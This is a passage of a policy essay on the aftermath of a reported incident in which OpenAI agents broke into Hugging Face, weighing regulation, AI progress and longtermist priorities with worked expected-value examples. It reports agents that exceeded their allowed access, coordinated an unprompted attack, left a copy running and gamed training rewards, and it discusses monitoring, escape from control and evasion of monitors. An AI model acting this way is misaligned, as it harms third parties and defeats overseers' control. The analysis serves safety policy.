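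The research that DeLeo and colleagues reviewed suggests that governments respond mainly to repeated problems. If so, the hearing and the accord were responses to a series of incidents, and the break-in was only one of the causes. Unlike the earlier cases, the break-in had a well-known victim, Hugging Face, which had already gone to the police, and OpenAI admitted responsibility, so nobody had to argue about whether AI was involved.

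### Looking for a slowdown

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six weeks after it disclosed its part in the break-in. The company trained the model on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It first offered the model to a limited group of businesses so they could fix weaknesses in their software, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes. In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of another model over safety concerns. These delays lasted only weeks or months and applied only to particular products.

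Competitors did not slow down noticeably. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that by 18 November Google had released four models in seven weeks. It ranked the newest third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI was therefore still near the front four months after the incident. It may have lost some customers or staff to rivals, but unlike Cruise in driverless cars, it did not lose enough to drop out of the leading group.

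Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). However, companies order chips and data centres long in advance, so most of this year's spending would have gone ahead even if the incident had frightened investors. Plans for 2028 would be a better test of whether the incident affected spending.

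On 22 November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026).

This is strong evidence that AI progress sped up in 2026, but weak evidence about the incident's effect. The acceleration began months before July, and a single rate for the whole period since then cannot show whether progress slowed temporarily after the incident. OpenAI's two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so it might not affect this measure.

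A two-week pause would be hard to detect even in the right data. If a measure triples every year, two weeks without growth leaves it only about 4% below its old path. The new monitoring may have a larger effect in the long run, since OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. But if computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, growth makes up for that 20% in about seven weeks, so a permanent safety measure can have very little effect on the speed of development.

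There is little evidence on whether the break-in changed public opinion. AP-NORC published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* in October 2026, but a single poll taken after the incident cannot measure a change, and many Americans were already worried about AI.

### Arguments over what went wrong

Kate Klonick, a law professor, thinks the incident could make regulation worse. In her view, the problem was that OpenAI had switched off its own safeguards and contained its models badly, with no outside oversight. She argues that OpenAI presented this mistake as proof of how powerful its models were, so its apology also served as an advertisement, though she does not suggest that it staged the break-in. Legislators who accept OpenAI's account will want a kill switch, which is a remedy for machines that are too powerful. She would instead require incident reports, independent audits of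 testing, security standards and clear liability.

Her argument matters for the long run because she expects the wrong rule to be hard to remove. Her example is the cookie notice. Almost everyone finds these notices annoying and fairly useless, but replacing them would take more political effort than starting from scratch would have. This path dependence in governance fits Freitas-Groff's results on how long laws last.

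Later evidence supports much of what she wrote in July. OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them when run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists the warnings that OpenAI missed. OpenAI staff noticed forbidden internet access on 26 May, resumed the tests on 7 July after a serious security alert, and found a last copy of a model still running on 29 July. Nguyen and colleagues think that words like "rogue" help the company avoid blame for these decisions.

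But poor safeguards only partly explain the incident. Nobody told the agents to work together or to attack another company, and they found flaws that no human had noticed. Better containment might stop today's models but fail against stronger ones. In Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the incident a major security failure that OpenAI turned into publicity, but still thinks its implications are real and extend well beyond one company. One of the investigators who studied the agents' behaviour is more alarmed, and calls the attack a major warning shot, possibly the last, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

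Hugging Face itself did not ask for new rules. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, found the agents' independence "quite mind-blowing" and later said that existing cybercrime laws were probably enough. If an AI incident killed several hundred patients, their families would probably be less accepting. Victims who demand a law can keep an issue alive for years, but this incident produced no such victims.

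The two sides disagree more about the danger than about policy. People who blame OpenAI's managers and people who fear the models could both support mandatory reporting and outside audits of tests. The White House accord, with its auditors and internal controls, is closer to Klonick's list than to a kill switch, although the companies can legally ignore it.

### Alarm before any disaster

Two later episodes show that people can react strongly to AI before it has done much damage. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by most websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because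 they feared that attackers with AI would strike before the patches were in place. Five days after the release, nobody had reported a mass attack. Because the disruption was brief and AI had helped to find the flaws, the episode gave website owners at least as much reason to use AI as to fear it.

In early December the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, after the companies told the government about weaknesses they had found. The companies responded on 5 December with *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models. The agency had privately tried to slow one branch of AI research without waiting for a disaster. Some of the most important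 changes after the hospital attack might also happen out of public view.

### How far this applies to larger disasters

Four and a half months is too short to judge whether Congress will act. If it took as long as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, it would not act until December 2027. Any bill this Congress does not pass will lapse in January, but its sponsors can reintroduce it, and Lieu will then be one of the leaders of the Democratic majority in the House.

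Five months without a federal law is only weak evidence that incidents like this rarely lead to one. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks it equally likely that such incidents usually lead to a federal law eventually and that they rarely do. The chance of a law within five months might be only 10% under the first theory and 3% under the second. After five months without a law, their confidence in the first theory should fall from 50% to about 48%.

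The incident's small size also limits the evidence. If Warner is right that Congress acts only after a severe shock, the response to a smaller incident is almost no guide to the response to a severe one. The causes would also differ, because criminals would have directed the attack on the hospitals, while nobody directed the one on Hugging Face. Governments might therefore respond to the hospital attack with tougher policing and do little about how companies test their models.

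The order of events is more likely to carry over. OpenAI changed its practices within days, the companies signed a voluntary accord after ten weeks, and there were still no binding federal rules after 19 weeks. If lock-in were only a year or two away, the quick voluntary measures might matter more than the laws, even though they are much easier to abandon. OpenAI's monitoring will be an early test of how long voluntary measures last, because every day it uses computing power that a competitor without monitoring could use for something else.

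## What this implies for priorities among AI risks

A mid-sized AI disaster would kill people and destroy property, and it might also change the long-run trajectory of civilisation. The immediate harm is a reason to prevent one even if AI development returns to its earlier path within a year. The long-run effect is much less certain but could matter far more, and most of the dispute over priorities is about how much weight to give it.

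### The direct harm

To decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, governments estimate what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying and use this to calculate the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million. Suppose the hospital attack would kill 400 people and do $4 billion in damage. At that figure, the deaths count as $4.7 billion and the total loss is about $8.7 billion. A safeguard that lowered the chance of the attack over the next decade from 30% to 25% would be worth about $440 million, before any discount for benefits that come later.

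Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley apply the same method to catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. They propose American measures against all three dangers, including research on AI safety, and expect them to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. If the measures lowered the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. Even at only $7 million per life and a steep discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion.

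Shulman and Thornley assume the tenth of a point rather than derive it, and argue that it is a low bar. On their cautious assumptions, the programme would fail the test if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 points. But their argument does not depend on future generations, since Americans already alive would receive about 79% of the years of life saved. It also leaves out the added benefit of preventing smaller disasters with the same measures.

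### Significance, persistence and contingency

For lasting effects, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, propose a formula:

change in value = significance × persistence × contingency

Persistence is how long a feature of the world lasts if the event happens. Contingency is the fraction of that time that the event added. Significance is the average value per year during the added time.

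Suppose the hospital attack leads to a licensing law in 2028, which saves 20 lives a year until legislators repeal it in 2068. Without the attack, the same law would have run from 2032 to 2068. Persistence is 40 years, but the attack accounts for only the first 4, so contingency is 4/40, or 0.1. The attack's effect through the law is therefore 20 × 40 × 0.1 = 80 lives saved, rather than the 800 we would get by crediting the attack with the whole law.

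Estimating the three factors separately and then multiplying their averages is risky. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the law lasts 100 years but would have passed without the attack, and a 50% chance that it lasts two years and passed only because of the attack. Average persistence is 51 years and average contingency is 0.5, which at 20 lives a year gives 510 lives. The correct figure is 20, the average of zero in the first case and 40 in the second. MacAskill and colleagues define the factors differently under uncertainty to avoid this mistake. The mistake would be easy to make about disasters, because the laws that last longest may not be the ones that disasters cause.

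### Effects that later events cancel

Persistence is hard to estimate over very long periods, because something may cancel an effect at any time. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models this for $1 million spent on preventing human extinction. The benefit would end if a later catastrophe destroyed civilisation anyway. It would also end at the point when, had humanity died out, another intelligent species would have taken its place. If such events come at a constant average rate of k per year, then

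chance that the effect still matters after t years = e^(−kt)

The curve has the same shape as the fading-gap formula, but here the effect keeps its full strength until some event cancels it, which takes 1/k years on average. If k were 1.4% a year, which corresponds to the 50-year half-life that Freitas-Groff found for laws, the effect would last about 72 years on average. A law that saved 20 lives a year and passed only because of the hospital attack would then save about 1,400 people, which is a large benefit but tiny compared with preventing extinction.

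Tarsney compares spending $1 million on the project against extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries, which he estimates would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. He makes cautious assumptions about the project and counts only its benefits more than 1,000 years from now. If people eventually settle other star systems, the project does more good than the health spending as long as k is below about 0.0135% a year, a half-life of roughly 5,000 years. If they stay on Earth, the half-life has to be at least about 58 million years. With more generous assumptions about the project and the future population, a half-life of about 115 years is enough.

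Nothing in the evidence on cities, beliefs or laws suggests that a disaster's effects would ordinarily have a half-life of 5,000 years. They could last that long if the disaster led to extinction or influenced a lock-in, after which k might fall almost to zero. Even a small chance of this can account for most of the effect's expected duration. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that k is 1% a year and a 0.1% chance that it is one in a million a year. The effect then lasts about 1,100 years on average, and the unlikely case contributes 1,000 of them. Tarsney finds that this kind of uncertainty strengthens the case for focusing on the far future, but that the case may then depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Some people think nobody should base decisions on such probabilities.

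### A delay compared with a permanent change

A slowdown in AI can look like a permanent effect, since everything that follows may happen later. Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, explains why a delay may still matter little in the long run. He draws the value of human life in each year as a curve, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. If all progress came slightly earlier and humanity still ended on the same date, people would in effect exchange a short period at today's level for one at the final level:

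gain = (value per year at the end − value per year now) × time gained

A delay has the opposite effect. In both cases, the size of the change does not depend on how long the future lasts. If the delay also postpones humanity's end, for instance because the technology that eventually destroys us arrives later, it adds time at today's level and is slightly good. But raising the chance of survival, or permanently improving every later year, is worth more the longer the future lasts.

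Ord calculates that if humanity has a million years ahead of it, most of them at a high level, bringing progress forward by one year is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. A two-year delay after the hospital attack would therefore be about as bad as lowering the chance of survival by two parts in a million. If governments used those two years to raise the chance of survival by one part in a thousand, the gain would be about 500 times the loss. A slowdown in AI alone would not delay all progress equally, so it might mainly change which technologies came first.

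Ord also applies a strict test of contingency. If somebody would have made the same improvement later, the event only brought it forward. Extinction passes this test easily because nobody can reverse it. A safety rule adopted after a disaster would usually fail it, unless lock-in came before anyone else would have adopted the rule.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a mid-sized AI disaster in the next decade and a 5% chance that such a disaster would have lasting effects, which would raise existential risk by 2 percentage points. The expected rise, meaning the average over all the possible outcomes, is

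0.30 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.03 points

Suppose also that existential risk is 10% and that another project could reduce it to 9.9%. That reduction of 0.1 percentage points is more than three times what preventing the disaster would achieve if the disaster had a 5% chance of lasting effects. If that chance is 50%, preventing the disaster reduces existential risk by 0.3 points and is the better choice. The two options are equal when the chance is about 17%.

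But few projects could eliminate the risk of a disaster. A project that cut it by a tenth, from 30% to 27%, would save at most 0.06 points, even if lasting effects were certain. So how much a given budget can change each risk matters as much as how long the effects last.

The calculation also assumes that lasting effects would be harmful. If the disaster made governments and developers more careful, its lasting effects could lower existential risk instead.

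| Chance of lasting effects | Change in existential risk if effects last | Expected change caused by the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Rise of 2 points | +0.03 points |
| 50% | Rise of 2 points | +0.3 points |
| 50% | Equal chances of a 2-point rise and a 2-point fall | 0 |
| 5% | Fall of 2 points | −0.03 points |
| 50% | Fall of 2 points | −0.3 points |

The longer a disaster's effects last, the larger the expected change, but persistence does not determine the direction of that change. After the Black Death, for example, serfdom declined in much of western Europe but grew in most of the east. Someone who cannot predict the direction has little reason to prevent or welcome a disaster for its long-run effects, but the deaths it would cause are still a strong reason to prevent it.

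In this example, the project against existential risk looks better even to someone who ignores future generations. If the existential catastrophe is extinction, 0.1 percentage points of risk represents eight million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. A 30% chance of the hospital attack represents 120 expected deaths. But it is much easier to check whether a hospital's backup systems work than whether a research project has lowered the risk of extinction by a hundredth. If the research project's true effect were far smaller than its supporters believed, preventing the hospital attack could look better.

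### Existential catastrophe alone, or more

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the best-known advocate of concentrating on existential catastrophe. His "Maxipok" rule of thumb tells people who want to do good impartially to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Someone who follows the rule need not ignore smaller disasters. In the worked example, they would count the 0.03 points of existential risk and compare that with what their effort could achieve elsewhere.

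*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, argues that Maxipok is too narrow. The rule would be right if nearly every possible future were either almost worthless or almost as good as possible. But the future's value could fall anywhere in between, because different groups might divide up its resources and use them well or badly. In the paper's example, a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes every later year 5% worse through authoritarian control. If a future without extinction is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it, yet following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government.

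Emergency powers adopted after the hospital attack could similarly make a second attack less likely but leave a country under permanent surveillance. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends working on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. In the worked example, a disaster that had already happened would just qualify, because a 5% chance of raising existential risk by 2 percentage points lowers the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from 90% to 89.9%. Decisions made in the months after a disaster might therefore deserve a great deal of attention, even from people who would not have spent much on preventing it.

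Defenders of Maxipok could reply that the effects of anything short of an existential catastrophe eventually fade. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that anyone who dismisses smaller disasters for this reason would also have to give less priority to preventing an AI takeover. If the objection were right, the only lasting loss would be the end of all civilisation descended from ours, and AI systems that replaced humanity might carry that civilisation on.

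Beckstead prefers to work on both extinction and other very large catastrophes. He expects that civilisation would recover from catastrophes short of extinction, but thinks the chance of an incomplete recovery is too large to ignore. His GiveWell essay also mentions practical reasons for this "dual focus". These catastrophes are more likely than extinction, so it may be easier to win support for preventing them and to work out what society should do about them. The practical reasons apply to mid-sized AI disasters at least as well, although his main argument, about incomplete recovery, does not.

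In the comments on the essay, Carl Shulman agreed with much of this but distinguished the total importance of a problem from the value of extra work on it. He thought most institutions gave extinction little extra priority, so good opportunities to reduce that risk might remain unused. Beckstead replied that both kinds of catastrophe, including AI systems that escape control and governments that use AI for oppression, were about equally neglected. Shulman accepted that neglect was only one of several factors.

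Extra money can do much more good when it goes to a neglected risk. As an invented example, suppose the world spends $10 billion a year on preventing AI-assisted cyberattacks and $100 million on preventing a loss of control over AI, and that doubling either budget would solve the same fraction of its problem. An extra $1 million would then make 100 times as much progress on loss of control as on cyberattacks. Cyberattacks would have to be 100 times as important in total for the money to do equal good there. Hospitals and software companies have a commercial reason to pay for protection because attacks already lose them money, but nobody has a comparable commercial reason to protect future generations.

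### Lasting benefits from other measures

The case for giving extinction priority usually assumes that the population would recover from anything less. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, tested this assumption in three models of how many children people have:

- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a catastrophe the survivors have more land each and raise larger families until the population recovers.
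- In a model where social norms determine family size, the survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. If half the population dies, it stays at half its old path until the norms change.
- In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern societies, a shortage of workers raises wages. Parents can afford more children, but time away from work costs them more. With standard figures, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13%, while larger losses grow.

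If a catastrophe destroys people and equipment in the same proportion, wages don't change and economic models typically predict a permanent loss. Alexandrie and Eden conclude that preventing such a catastrophe could be as cost-effective as preventing extinction. But they assume that governments already divide their spending among risks in the best way for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley's calculation suggests that governments spend too little on the largest catastrophes. If so, there would be better opportunities to reduce those risks than Alexandrie and Eden's model assumes.

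Their result doesn't favor preventing AI disasters over other ways of saving lives either. If saving lives can permanently raise the population, so can distributing bed nets against malaria. Alexandrie and Eden estimate that this costs about $45,000 per life, with $5,000 going to the nets and $40,000 to investment that gives the extra people as much capital as everyone else. The hospital safeguard would cost $440 million and prevent 20 expected deaths and $200 million in expected damage, for a net cost of $12 million per life. A rich country might pay that to protect its own citizens, but a donor who valued all lives equally could save far more people elsewhere.

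Alexandrie and Eden caution against taking their estimates literally, since nobody knows how people will reproduce in the distant future. They add that AI might make the Malthusian model relevant again if machine labour multiplied until it ran short of energy or land. In that case, the population would recover from a smaller catastrophe after all.

### The argument from lost warnings

If a disaster would make the world more careful, preventing it could raise existential risk. This is the reasoning behind Cappelen and colleagues' story of the city saved in 2030. In the last row of the table above, preventing the disaster raises existential risk by 0.3 percentage points, or 24 million expected deaths if the catastrophe is extinction. So the argument is strong if its assumptions are right.

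But people die in a disaster whether or not anyone learns from it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* estimates that Covid-19 caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, and counts it as a case where great harm did not lead to adequate prevention. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore says people on her side often tell her they just have to hope for warning shots. She replies that "regulation cannot be written in blood alone". The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recommends acting on the warnings that already exist.

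People can learn some of the same lessons from near misses, without the deaths. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that its training had rewarded cheating, and it extended its monitoring. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster has a 5% chance of leading to lasting caution and a well-investigated near miss has a 1% chance. If their effects are independent, the chance that at least one of ten such near misses leads to lasting caution is nearly 10%. Near misses are also likely to be more common than disasters, as they are in aviation, where investigators study minor failures to prevent crashes.

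Near misses have drawbacks as warnings. The break-in changed OpenAI's practices much faster than it changed the law, and Congress may need a bigger shock before it acts. People can also take a near miss as proof that the danger was exaggerated, as some do with the false alarms of the Cold War.

Safeguards can sometimes prevent the harm and still preserve the warning. If monitoring catches a gang using an AI system to search hospital software for weaknesses, the hospitals stay open and investigators have a record of what the system did. That record would be lost if the developer retrained the system until the behaviour became rare and told nobody. The risk of losing warnings is therefore a good reason to prefer safeguards that leave evidence, though it is a poor reason to go without safeguards.

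Some safeguards also reduce existential risk directly. Monitoring that detects criminals may help to detect an AI system trying to escape its developer's control, and secure storage makes it harder for criminals or such a system to copy a dangerous model. An AI that understood the monitoring might still evade it, so success against criminals would not prove that the same tools could contain a superintelligence.

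### Measures that make sense on all three views

People can agree on some policies without first settling whether a disaster's effects fade, last or depend on timing.

| Measure | If effects fade | If effects last | If timing decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | Helps others avoid the same harm | Makes it likelier that laws address the real cause | Reveals dangers while there is time to act |
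| Policies drafted in advance | Reduce harm soon after the disaster | Make a useful law more likely than a hasty one | Shorten the wait for new rules |
| Outside audits of monitoring and tests | Prevent some attacks | Can cover loss of control as well as crime | Can start before any disaster |
| Expiry dates for emergency powers | Cost little | Make it harder for temporary powers to become permanent | Help if the powers expire before lock-in |

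Reporting only works this way if the law covers events that did little damage, and California's and New York's laws did not cover the July break-in. Requiring confidential reports of near misses would give regulators far more cases to learn from, though they would need enough staff to read them.

*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that almost nobody is working on what to do after a warning, particularly an ambiguous one, and that this work could have a large effect. People rarely apply the lessons of one danger to another without prompting, so a bill drafted for use after a cyberattack could also include rules for testing AI systems that might escape control. Such a bill would be useful even if the attack influenced public opinion for only a few months.

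*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major international laws should lapse unless governments renew them, especially those on space resources and the rights of digital beings. The same rule could limit surveillance powers adopted after an AI disaster, but it would also end useful safety rules once the public had lost interest. Legislators could put expiry dates on emergency powers and make reporting duties permanent.

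Other measures make sense only for some organizations. Better backup systems in hospitals would save lives in an attack but do little to reduce the risk of extinction. A health ministry should probably still buy them, because its job is to protect patients and it has few ways to influence how developers train AI. A foundation that can pay for either backup systems or research on loss of control has to make the comparison in the worked example, and should carefully estimate how much its money would change each risk.
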